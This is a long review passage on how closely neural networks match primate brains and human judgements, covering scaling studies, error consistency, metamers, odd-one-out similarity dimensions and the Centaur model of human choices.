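According to the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024, the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, so the more alike any two successful networks are likely to be. There are many ways to tell a red square from a blue one, but probably far fewer to recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. A brain and a network that can both do the harder task should therefore have much in common.

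Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the principle for idealised networks in *Contravariance Theory*. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a graph of its response has a kink at zero. Suppose a linear map turns one network's activity into another's at two successive layers. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so every unit the first network uses for the task must correspond to a single unit in the second, apart from a change of scale. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the minimum number of units a layer needs to solve it. If a task needs 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 90% of the layer's units have exact counterparts in the other network.

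They also proved that if two networks have no spare units and their last layers match linearly, all their earlier layers match linearly too. This rules out the method Braun and colleagues used to hide elephants in a network's middle layer, which relied on a network that either had no kinks or had plenty of spare units.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable. Their theorems support this only for networks close to the minimum size for their task, and the networks in use have a lot of spare capacity. The principle also applies to comparisons between tasks at a fixed network size. Enlarging a network while keeping its task the same should make convergence less likely, because a larger network has more ways to do the task. In practice, developers have used both larger networks and more varied pictures, and the principle doesn't predict which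 change has the larger effect.

### Six hundred networks trained from scratch

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, ran the most controlled test so far. Earlier comparisons mostly used networks that researchers could download, which differed simultaneously in size, training data and training method. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks themselves and varied these factors separately. They used several standard designs, including ResNet-18, which they built at widths from one-sixteenth to four times the usual. They drew training pictures from either ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories) or EcoSet (1.5 million in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people). They trained some networks on the full set and others on as little as one picture per category.

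Gokce and Schrimpf compared each network with recordings from monkeys. The V1 and V2 recordings covered about 100 neurons in each area and 315 pictures of textures. The V4 and IT recordings covered 88 and 168 electrodes, respectively, and 2,560 pictures. They measured the neural score by linear predictivity, fitting the regression on 90% of the pictures and testing it on the rest. For behaviour, they used 240 pictures and compared the network's pattern of confusions, such as how often it mistook one kind of animal for another, with that of primates. They divided every score by its noise ceiling, so 1 is a perfect match.

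They then fitted a curve to each kind of score, where C is the computation spent on training in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C<sup>−0.06</sup>

neural match: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C<sup>−0.16</sup>

The first number in each formula is the score that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. The curves give these values:

| Training computation | Behaviour | Neural match |
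|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> operations (C = 10<sup>3</sup>) | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> operations (C = 10<sup>6</sup>) | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> operations (C = 10<sup>9</sup>), extrapolated | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Training ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, for 100 passes through ImageNet takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The middle row is therefore close to the scale of the experiments, but the last row is almost certainly far beyond it. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

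If the curves hold, a thousandfold increase in computation from the middle row raises the behavioural score by 0.21 and the neural score by only 0.04. The behavioural curve has no ceiling below 1, but "approaches perfect behaviour" is more a description of the formula than a forecast. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 13% of the remaining distance to 1, so a score of 0.9 would take about 10<sup>32</sup> operations, far more than any training run to date.

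Adding training data improved the overall match more than enlarging the network. The most efficient way to use ten times the computation is to train a network twice as large on about five times as many samples. The benefit of scaling was smallest in V1, increased through V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour. Training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match. The contravariance principle would predict this for such an easy task, but the reason may also be that digits look nothing like the test pictures.

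Networks of different designs plateaued at similar levels. With self-supervised training, which uses no category labels, behavioural scores also rose while neural scores levelled off. The same pattern appeared in 94 networks trained by other groups, some on far larger collections of pictures.

### How much of the result comes from the measurements

Both curves are imperfect measures of what they are named for. The neural curve is based on a few hundred recording sites in a handful of areas, and a hundred electrodes may miss what large networks have in common with the rest of IT. The linear fit is also limited, because it uses only about 2,300 pictures to estimate the weights for a layer that may have many thousands of units. A large network could therefore contain a better match to a neuron than the regression finds, which would make the scores level off too soon. Noise in the recordings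 is a less likely explanation for the leveling off, since the scores are already adjusted for it.

The linear fit can also inflate a network's neural score. Untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, had substantial neural scores but behavioural scores of almost zero. Some of the neural score therefore comes from how the network is wired rather than from training. This would shrink the differences in neural score between small and large networks, and it fits the earlier finding that linear predictivity sometimes fails to separate trained networks from untrained ones.

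The behavioural score has a different problem. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a new classifier on each network's activity for 2,160 labelled pictures and recorded that classifier's confusions on the 240 test pictures, instead of using the network's own answers. A rising score could mean that larger networks see in a more primate-like way, or that their activity makes the categories easier for a classifier to learn.

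The score also rose as accuracy rose. A network that gets most pictures wrong cannot have the same confusions as an animal that gets most of them right, so much of the early improvement probably just reflects better accuracy. The relation must break down at very high accuracy, because a network that made no mistakes would have no confusions to compare. The gap between the curves therefore shows that the behavioural score can keep rising while the neural match barely changes, but it doesn't show that the networks' remaining errors are becoming more human.

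### Agreement on errors

Error consistency, which corrects for chance agreement, addresses that question more directly. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare 52 networks with people. Both sorted altered pictures into 16 categories. There were 17 kinds of alteration, such as turning a picture into a sketch or changing its texture. Most experiments had four to six human participants. People agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than the networks agreed with people. The network closest to people was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with their captions.

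Klein and colleagues reanalysed these results, among others, by recalculating them on 10,000 random resamples of the trials. The gap between people and networks remained, but every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that uses the same human data, the CLIP network stayed first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. These data can therefore support the claim that training on captions or very large datasets helped, but not a smooth curve of human-likeness against size.

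Part of the gap may also come from the comparison itself, because people were closer in accuracy to each other than to the networks. Klein and colleagues recommend accuracy of around 75% and at least 1,000 trials per observer, but few experiments with people have included that many trials.

### More accurate networks and worse predictions

Even before Gokce and Schrimpf measured their plateau, higher accuracy no longer reliably meant better predictions of IT activity. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that, on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score, the best neural scores fell as networks became more accurate on ImageNet. They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. A network with 74.3% accuracy predicted those neurons as well as one with 84.9%. Neither self-supervised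 training nor training on more internet images removed the trade-off between accuracy and neural prediction.

These recordings also suggested a possible cause. The experimenters had shifted each picture around while the monkey looked at a fixed point, which let them map the parts of the picture that each neuron responded to. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues that usually accompany faces, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. The sample was narrow, because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the electrodes were in patches of IT that respond especially to faces.

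In their 2025 follow-up, Linsley and colleagues report that the best match to IT on Brain-Score rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half of the variation in the recordings, then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, matched IT no better than the small MobileNetV3 from 2019.

The team also compared the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on. Participants in an online game highlighted the regions they thought would help a student recognise the object. For each network, the researchers calculated which pixels most affected its decision. The network that agreed best with people captured about half of the variation in what they highlighted, and agreement dropped sharply among networks that recognised objects more accurately. Some of those networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks, like the hypothetical network that answers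 "fox" because of the grass, though their answers were usually right.

Linsley and colleagues partly reversed the trend with a training method called the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network when the pixels important to its decision differ from those that people highlighted. They trained six networks this way, using human maps for 200,000 pictures, and the six predicted IT significantly better than the best ordinary network. This is probably the best evidence here that matching human behaviour can also bring a network's internal activity closer to the brain's, but the behavioural data were unusually rich because people had marked the reasons for their answers as well as giving the answers. The maps also make it easier to see which part of a picture a network depends on, though not what its units represent.

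Gokce and Schrimpf's results qualify this finding, because their controlled networks levelled off and did not clearly decline. Linsley and colleagues compared networks built by many groups over a decade, so something other than accuracy may also have changed. They looked for such a factor among the more accurate networks, but size, design and training data did not explain which ones matched IT better. A plateau is well supported, but the decline may depend on the choice of networks and recordings.

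### Pictures that only a network recognises

The comparisons so far all use pictures that people can recognise at least some of the time. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for different pictures that a network treats as the same. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. The researchers started from random noise and gradually adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog. Since each layer depends only on the layer before it, all later layers matched too, and the network labelled the result "dog".

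If a network ignores the same differences as people do, people should also see a dog. People did see one when the researchers matched an early layer, where the result looked much like the original photograph. When the researchers matched one of the last layers, most results looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. This happened for ten standard vision networks, including those then ranked first, second and fourth at predicting brain activity. Five of the ten were trained on especially large datasets. Speech networks failed similarly, producing metamers that the networks recognized as clear words but that sounded like noise to people.

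Self-supervised training did not make metamers from the networks' final layers easier to recognise, and neither did training networks to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, made metamers considerably easier to recognise, though still much harder than natural pictures.

A network's score for predicting brain activity had no statistically significant relation to how recognisable its metamers were. Neither did its accuracy on the altered pictures from the error-consistency benchmark (correlation −0.17). A network can therefore recognise sketches and silhouettes well, which is one of the more human-like abilities of vision models, and still classify an image that looks like static as a dog.

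Other networks usually failed to recognise a network's late metamers, and their success rate closely tracked people's. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, not from a machine way of seeing that they all share. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that *ensemble metamers*, pictures optimised to match several networks at once, can look natural and recognisable, while late metamers from single networks still do not. These results fit the contravariance principle. The task requires networks to share some structure, which people share too, but each network's spare capacity leaves room for quirks.

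People may have such quirks too. Nobody can make metamers for a particular person's brain, because that would require full access to its activity and connections. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and some design changes reduced the quirks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them. This does not show that human brains lack them. The test also uses pictures that no one sees in ordinary life, and two systems could represent every real photograph alike and still differ on static. That difference matters for an argument about what a network's internals are in general, but it may not matter for predicting the network's responses to photographs.

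### Brain scans and larger models

Two recent studies found that better or larger models match human brains more closely. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with brain scans of four people who viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. Vision networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.53. In a linear fit, accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in brain match between networks, so it predicts the match only loosely. The gains in brain match became smaller as accuracy rose.

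The language models took captions of the photographs as input, and their scores on language benchmarks had a correlation of 0.89 with how closely they matched brain activity. That activity was recorded while people looked at pictures, so the correlation concerns what the pictures meant to them and cannot show that the models process language as people do.

Shen and colleagues also followed some networks through training. One family of vision networks reached about 85% of its final brain match after only 20% of training, before most of its improvement in accuracy. In 2025 the researchers suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards high performance. The version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 more cautiously calls brain match an early correlate of learning. It adds tests in which brain match predicted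 later performance better than performance predicted later brain match. The 2026 description is safer because general visual features could develop first and improve both scores.

The other study controlled the training. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, and used them to predict fMRI scans from eight people. The average correlation rose with every increase in size:

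| Parameters | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The averages are low partly because they cover many small patches of cortex, some of which respond weakly to pictures. The largest model in the study, with 7 billion parameters, reached a correlation of about 0.45 in the best patch. Its average was only about 0.09, but Raugel and colleagues analysed it separately, so that figure may not be comparable with those in the table. The gains from size came mostly in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and were much smaller in V1 and V2.

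Among models of the same size and training length, one trained on 10 million everyday photographs matched the brain better than those trained on as many satellite images or microscope images of cells. Those two still came to match the brain better as they trained. The order of the models' layers also resembled the order of processing in the brain, with early layers best predicting V1 and the first responses after a picture appeared, and later layers best predicting higher areas and later responses. The researchers measured the timing of responses with magnetic sensors in a separate group of four people. The models came to match early visual areas quickly but needed far more training to match the prefrontal cortex.

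### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less about size than they appear to. The largest model in the table has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its correlation is 0.011 higher, an 11% increase. On Gokce and Schrimpf's neural curve, a thousandfold increase in computation from 10<sup>19</sup> operations adds about 10%. The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but both results show small gains from large increases. Raugel and colleagues had enough data to show that the differences between sizes were statistically reliable, which is compatible with a curve that is levelling off.

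The choice of brain areas probably explains some of the remaining difference. Gokce and Schrimpf's recordings end at IT, and scale helped most in the highest of the areas they covered. Raugel and colleagues also looked at the prefrontal cortex and found that size helped most there. These networks may already match early visual areas nearly as well as they can, while their match to higher areas could still improve.

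The measures also differ. An electrode records one or a few neurons, while each point in an fMRI scan pools a very large number of them. A network could get the broad arrangement of objects right, and so match the scans, without matching individual neurons any better. Shen and colleagues used a measure with no fitted weights that compares which pictures each system treats as similar. One setting determines whether the comparison depends mainly on very similar pictures or on broader resemblances. As they moved it towards broader resemblances, the relative match to V1 fell and the match to several higher areas rose. Changing only this setting could therefore change which parts of the brain networks appear to resemble.

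Linsley and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both drew their networks from the same public library, so differences between the sets of networks explain less than one might expect. But the two groups analysed the networks differently. A correlation across 594 networks, from weak to excellent, can be positive even if the best few have stopped improving. Linsley and colleagues focused on the highest neural score at each level of accuracy, which would reveal a decline among the best networks. The images may also matter. Much of the older monkey data came from greyscale images of computer-generated objects, while the people in the scanner saw natural scenes.

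A direct test would compare the same networks with both the monkey recordings and the human scans, using the same pictures and both kinds of measure. Until someone does this, the evidence favours modest convergence that slows as models grow, with large differences remaining in what each network ignores. Among networks already good at the task, better behaviour has been weak evidence of a closer internal match to the brain. But most of these experiments measured behaviour by the choice of a label, which reveals little about how a person or a network relates one object to another.

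## Judgements of which object is the odd one out

Psychologists study how similar objects seem to people by showing them three pictures and asking which is least like the other two. This gives information that labels don't, since calling a picture "dog" doesn't show whether dogs seem closer to wolves or to sofas. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra over a cat and a dog, but people disagree when the other two pictures are a knife and a table. Participants don't have to rate anything on a scale or say which property they used. The third picture also changes which properties matter. A lemon and a tennis ball make a natural pair beside a spade, but less so beside an orange.

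The largest collection of these judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. The psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues assembled the database. About 12,300 people recruited online gave 4.7 million usable answers, which cover fewer than one in 200 of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Because of the noise ceiling described earlier, no model can predict much more than 67% of individual answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

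### From choices to dimensions

The answers don't reveal which properties people used, so researchers infer them. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) sets out a widely used method, SPoSE. It gives every object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and takes the similarity s of two objects to be the dot product of their lists. The more similar two objects are, the likelier the third is to be the odd one out:

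P(k is the odd one out) = exp(s<sub>ij</sub>) / (exp(s<sub>ij</sub>) + exp(s<sub>ik</sub>) + exp(s<sub>jk</sub>))

The numbers start out random, and a fitting procedure adjusts them until the formula predicts people's choices as well as it can. It allows no negative numbers and pushes most of the rest towards zero. Suppose it ends up with these values:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
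|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Banana | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The strawberry and banana have a similarity of 4, the strawberry and fire engine 3, and the banana and fire engine 0. The formula then gives the fire engine a 72% chance of being the odd one out, the banana 27% and the strawberry 1%. The procedure receives no words, so people name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on each. Here they would probably choose "food", "red" and "vehicle".

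The choices alone do not determine these dimensions, because rotating every object's list of numbers in the same way would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. The ban on negative numbers and the preference for zeros favour one set of axes over another. Researchers adopted these constraints partly because they tend to produce axes that people can name, so some of the readability of the human dimensions comes from the method.

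### Which models agree with people

To give a network the same test, a researcher records its activity for each of the three pictures, finds the two most similar patterns and counts the remaining picture as the network's choice. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) did this with a wide range of vision models in *Human alignment of neural network representations* and found that size and architecture had almost no effect on agreement with people. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly mattered either, with a correlation of 0.10. Training data and the training objective mattered much more. ResNet-50, a standard network, agreed with people to quite different degrees depending on its training objective, while different architectures trained on the same objective scored about the same.

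The same pattern appeared in two other datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. By contrast, the behavioural scores in the previous section, which came from confusions between labels, rose with scale.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation to each network's activity so that it predicted human choices better. Networks trained on captioned images, or on a very large set of labelled ones, then did clearly best, predicting 60% to 61.5% of choices. The dimensions inferred from people's own choices predicted 64%. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images but gave similar results, so more data of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the gap. Networks trained on EcoSet, a dataset chosen to suit people, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did.

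Later comparisons favour models that also learn from language. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that representations based on language models best accounted for human similarity judgements. Size may also matter more for models that can answer questions about pictures. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked such models to rate how similar pairs of rocks looked. Larger models generally agreed better with people, with some clear exceptions. Agreement also depends on what is being compared. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and people made the same choice on only 47% of triplets of materials.

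### The same choices for different reasons

An agreement score does not show which properties a network and a person have in common. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same method to infer dimensions from both. They recorded activity just before the output layer of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. From this activity they calculated the network's odd one out for 20 million triplets. The resulting dimensions therefore describe the network's internal activity, whereas the human dimensions describe only what people chose. The network's dimensions captured 84% of the variation in similarity between its representations of the pictures.

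The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The closeness of the two counts means little, because the same method found 45 dimensions for people in an earlier, smaller set of judgements.

Two experts then judged what kind of property each dimension reflected, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as "food" or "technology", grouping objects by what they are or what they are for. Most of the network's dimensions were either visual, such as "round" or "green", or a mix of visual and semantic. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, the one trained on captions.

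The experts also found the dimensions of every network less interpretable than the human ones. For VGG-16 the difference in number was small. They could not tell what kind of property 6 of its 70 dimensions reflected, compared with 5 of the 68 human ones. But those 6 dimensions made up 8.0% of the total weight, compared with 3.8% for the 5 human ones.

Most of the network's dimensions therefore looked readable, and they passed three further tests. Heat maps showed that dimensions responded to the parts of a picture that their labels suggested. When an image generator was set to make pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, the pictures fitted its label. Editing photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black, largely changed the scores in the expected direction.

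The labels looked less accurate when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones. Correlations between matched dimensions reached 0.80, but even closely matched dimensions differed in which objects they covered. Animals consistently scored high on the human "animal" dimension, but some scored very low on the network's counterpart, where cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. The network's "string" dimension also included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

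To see which dimensions decided each choice, the researchers deleted them one at a time and recalculated the probabilities. In the example above, deleting "food" cuts the fire engine's chance of being the odd one out from 72% to 5%. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed ones mattered more for the network. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice because of quite different dimensions. For example, a person might pick the fire engine because the other two objects are food, while a network might pick it because the other two have smooth, rounded outlines.

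This is direct evidence that matching choices can come from different representations, but it has two limits. VGG-16 dates from 2014, and later networks trained on richer data may rely less on visual properties. The comparison is also between a network's activity and considered human judgements. People may rely more on visual properties when they simply recognise an object, a possibility Mahner and colleagues leave open.

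### Why a plausible label is weak evidence

People usually name a dimension by looking at pictures that score high on it. In this study, 12 volunteers saw 30 pictures per dimension, starting with the highest-scoring and going down to about the top third. People could label a dimension "animal" because the first rows are full of animals, even if it responds to fur, foliage and wire mesh, which often appear in photographs of animals.

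The highest-scoring pictures also cannot show whether the label fits lower-scoring ones, as in the earlier example of dogs and shaggy carpets. Heat maps and generated pictures have the same weakness when they start from high-scoring images. Editing photographs is a better test because it can show that a supposed cause has no effect, but it only covers the changes somebody thought to make. The human dimensions revealed the problem because they gave a score for every object, including animals to which the network gave low scores.

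A dimension may still be readable when one label for it fails, because another label might fit. For example, "things photographed in zoos and gardens" might predict the network's animal dimension rather well.

A larger study suggests that readability and human-likeness do tend to go together in vision networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 networks and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Volunteers then viewed the top 64 pictures for each of about 1,000 dimensions. They found 78% of the least recurrent dimensions uninterpretable, compared with only 4% of the most recurrent, and most of the other 96% grouped objects by meaning.

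The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half. Widely shared dimensions also better predicted activity in monkey IT cortex. Larger networks did not have more of these dimensions, which fits the earlier finding that size made little difference to agreement with people.

However, the dimensions found in only one network contributed as much to its similarity structure as the shared ones did, so someone who could read every shared dimension would still miss much of how the network arranges pictures. Some of the rest may be unreadable because the method cannot recover features stored in superposition. The shared dimensions may also be less readable than they seem, since the volunteers judged them only by the pictures that scored highest on them.

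### When the best predictor is the wrong network

Fitting a network to human choices raises its score but makes the score harder to interpret. In the simulations described earlier, Avitan and Golan generated artificial choices from one of 20 fitted networks and tested whether that network predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, a different network predicted them best more than a fifth of the time. The fitting was very flexible because it multiplied a layer's activity by a square matrix, which has 4 million adjustable weights for a layer of 2,000 units. On the real human data, several networks came close to the ceiling after fitting, and none was significantly better than all the others.

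The test was even less accurate with less data. It identified the right network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000, which is typical of small-scale experiments. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions, so that all had the same number of weights, did not help.

The mistakes were also systematic. One CLIP network was repeatedly the best predictor of choices that other networks had generated. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second place, on average, at predicting their own choices. Avitan and Golan traced much of this to the fitting, which shifted all the networks towards the same human-like arrangement of objects. The networks that the fitting changed most tended to be the hardest to identify afterwards. In a larger set of 30 networks, the procedure was right only 73.7% of the time at the easier task of telling whether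 the generating network had learned from labels, from captions or from pictures alone.

A high score after fitting shows that a network's activity contains enough information to reconstruct many human choices. It doesn't show that the network already arranged objects as people do, because the fitting may have produced that arrangement. Unlike in the simulation, the candidates in a real experiment never include the human brain, so the best predictor of human behaviour can have the wrong representation.

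One of the two main findings of Muttenthaler and colleagues, that size and architecture made little difference, held even without fitting, so it stands. The other, that captioned and very large datasets gave an advantage, was consistent only after fitting, so it is less secure as a claim about what the networks had learned by themselves. Avitan and Golan found that leaving out the fitting made networks easier to tell apart, but also made them noticeably worse at predicting people's judgements.

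Another option is to train the network itself on human judgements. Mahner and colleagues (2026) examined nine networks trained this way. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other networks, and the training also improved predictions of monkey IT activity, which it had not targeted. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle both text and images. It uses the deletion method described above to identify which of 66 human dimensions most influenced each human choice.

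### Models that answer the question themselves

Researchers can ask multimodal language models directly which object is the odd one out. Du, Fu and colleagues (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, 2024) gave two models the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. Google's Gemini Pro Vision received the photographs, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received short definitions of the objects. They then ran SPoSE on each model's answers and kept 66 dimensions, to match the number found for people.

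People could describe 57 of Gemini's 66 dimensions with a single clear label, compared with 60 for GPT-3.5 and 62 for the human data. Forty-two of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, but neither had the separate dimensions for red and black that people had. GPT-3.5 drew finer distinctions of meaning, such as between wild animals and livestock or between frozen treats and hot drinks. It might group two objects because both were protective, while people grouped some because both were red. Both models are now several generations old, so newer ones may have closed some of these gaps.

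Sanders and colleagues tested a narrower domain in more detail. They had vision-language models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs among 360 photographs of rocks, on a scale from 1 to 9. From each model's ratings they built a map in eight dimensions, placing similar rocks close together, and rotated it to line up with a map based on human judgements. For two older kinds of network, CLIP and ResNet-50, they used distances between activity patterns instead of ratings. The table gives the correlation with people along four of the dimensions and the average over all eight:

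| Model | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The researchers also used the maps to predict how people learning geology would classify 120 rocks into ten categories. They assumed that a learner assigns a rock to a category according to its total similarity to the category's known members. GPT-4o's map explained 89% of the variation in people's answers, and the human map explained 83.5%. The human map was at a disadvantage because it was noisy. Most pairs of rocks had received only one or two human ratings, whereas GPT-4o had rated every pair. When the researchers added five further properties of the rocks, the difference almost disappeared.

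### Whether the objection reaches these studies

Avitan and Golan's objection mostly doesn't apply to the dimensions that Du and colleagues found. Those dimensions came from each model's own answers and were not fitted to human choices, so fitting could not have made them human-like. The objection does apply to part of the study's comparison with brain scans. On a measure that compares similarity structures, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. On a more flexible measure, which fits weights to each point in the scan, GPT-3.5's dimensions reached 90% and Gemini's nearly equalled the human ones, so much of the difference no longer showed.

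The rock study did fit its maps to human data, but with far less freedom. Rotating, shifting and rescaling an eight-dimensional map uses 44 adjustable numbers, while the rocks have 2,880 coordinates. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's map two more dimensions before rotating it, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Ten random dimensions, fitted as well as possible to one property of 360 rocks, would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.17, so GPT-4o's ratings must have contained information about hue.

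A bigger problem for both studies is that they derive their dimensions from the models' answers alone, without examining internal activity. In two open models, Du and colleagues compared the similarities between objects implied by the model's choices with those in its internal activity. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a text model, and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. Qwen2-VL's choices matched human similarities much better than its internal activity did (0.70 compared with 0.42), while Llama's choices and activity matched them nearly equally well (0.51 and 0.49).

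The Qwen2-VL figures may overstate the gap. The activity was recorded in the part of the model that processes images, before the language part had compared the three objects, and a later layer might match the choices better. The same issue complicates the table of rocks, where the two lowest-scoring models are also the two measured by their activity. Sanders and colleagues suggest that asking for a rating makes a model compare the two pictures, a comparison that separate activity patterns cannot capture. They also caution that a matching arrangement doesn't explain how a model makes its judgements.

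Models can judge similarity well while lacking simpler visual skills. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing the lengths of lines. A model's answers may also depend on how a question is asked. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier work in which the conceptual structure inferred from language models changed with the task, while people's stayed consistent across cultures. If so, a map of a model's concepts based on one kind of question may not describe the concepts it uses for another.

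The comparison with VGG-16 gives another reason to doubt the labels. Some of VGG-16's dimensions closely matched human ones but still left out animals or included cages. Du and colleagues counted a correlation above 0.4 as strong, but two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation, so they could differ a great deal and still be given the same label.

A more direct test would be to find the direction in a model's activity that best tracks one of its inferred dimensions, such as shininess, and weaken it. If the model uses that dimension, it should stop rating shiny rocks as similar but still rate dark rocks as similar.

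## Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in experiments

Most of the studies above compared already trained networks with people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model, Centaur, to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, including the odd-one-out task. The training used no brain data, but afterwards the model's internal activity predicted human brain activity better than before. This tests more directly whether human-like behaviour implies human-like internals, and it covers far more kinds of behaviour than recognising objects.

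### From transcripts to a model

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as a text transcript, from the instructions to the last key press. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. Each line of the transcript gives a description of a tree, the name of the garden, the key the participant pressed and the points it earned. In other experiments, people gamble on slot machines, remember items or plan several steps ahead.

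Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small correction to each of its main weight matrices. Where Llama multiplies an input X by a matrix W, Centaur computes

XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so the correction depends on only eight weighted combinations of the input. The factor α sets the correction's strength. The corrections add 0.15% to the model's parameters. The training error counted only the participants' responses, so learning to reproduce the instructions did not reduce it.

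### Scores against specialist models

The researchers kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over choices. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58 and a set of specialist cognitive models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist models. Centaur beat the specialist model in all but one experiment.

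Centaur was compared with 14 specialist models, each built for one kind of task, such as prospect theory for choices between gambles. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialist models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but here each model used the same parameters for every participant. Centaur could adjust to a participant's habits using the transcript so far.

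Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that differed from its training data:

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| "Maggie's farm", a gambling task | A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

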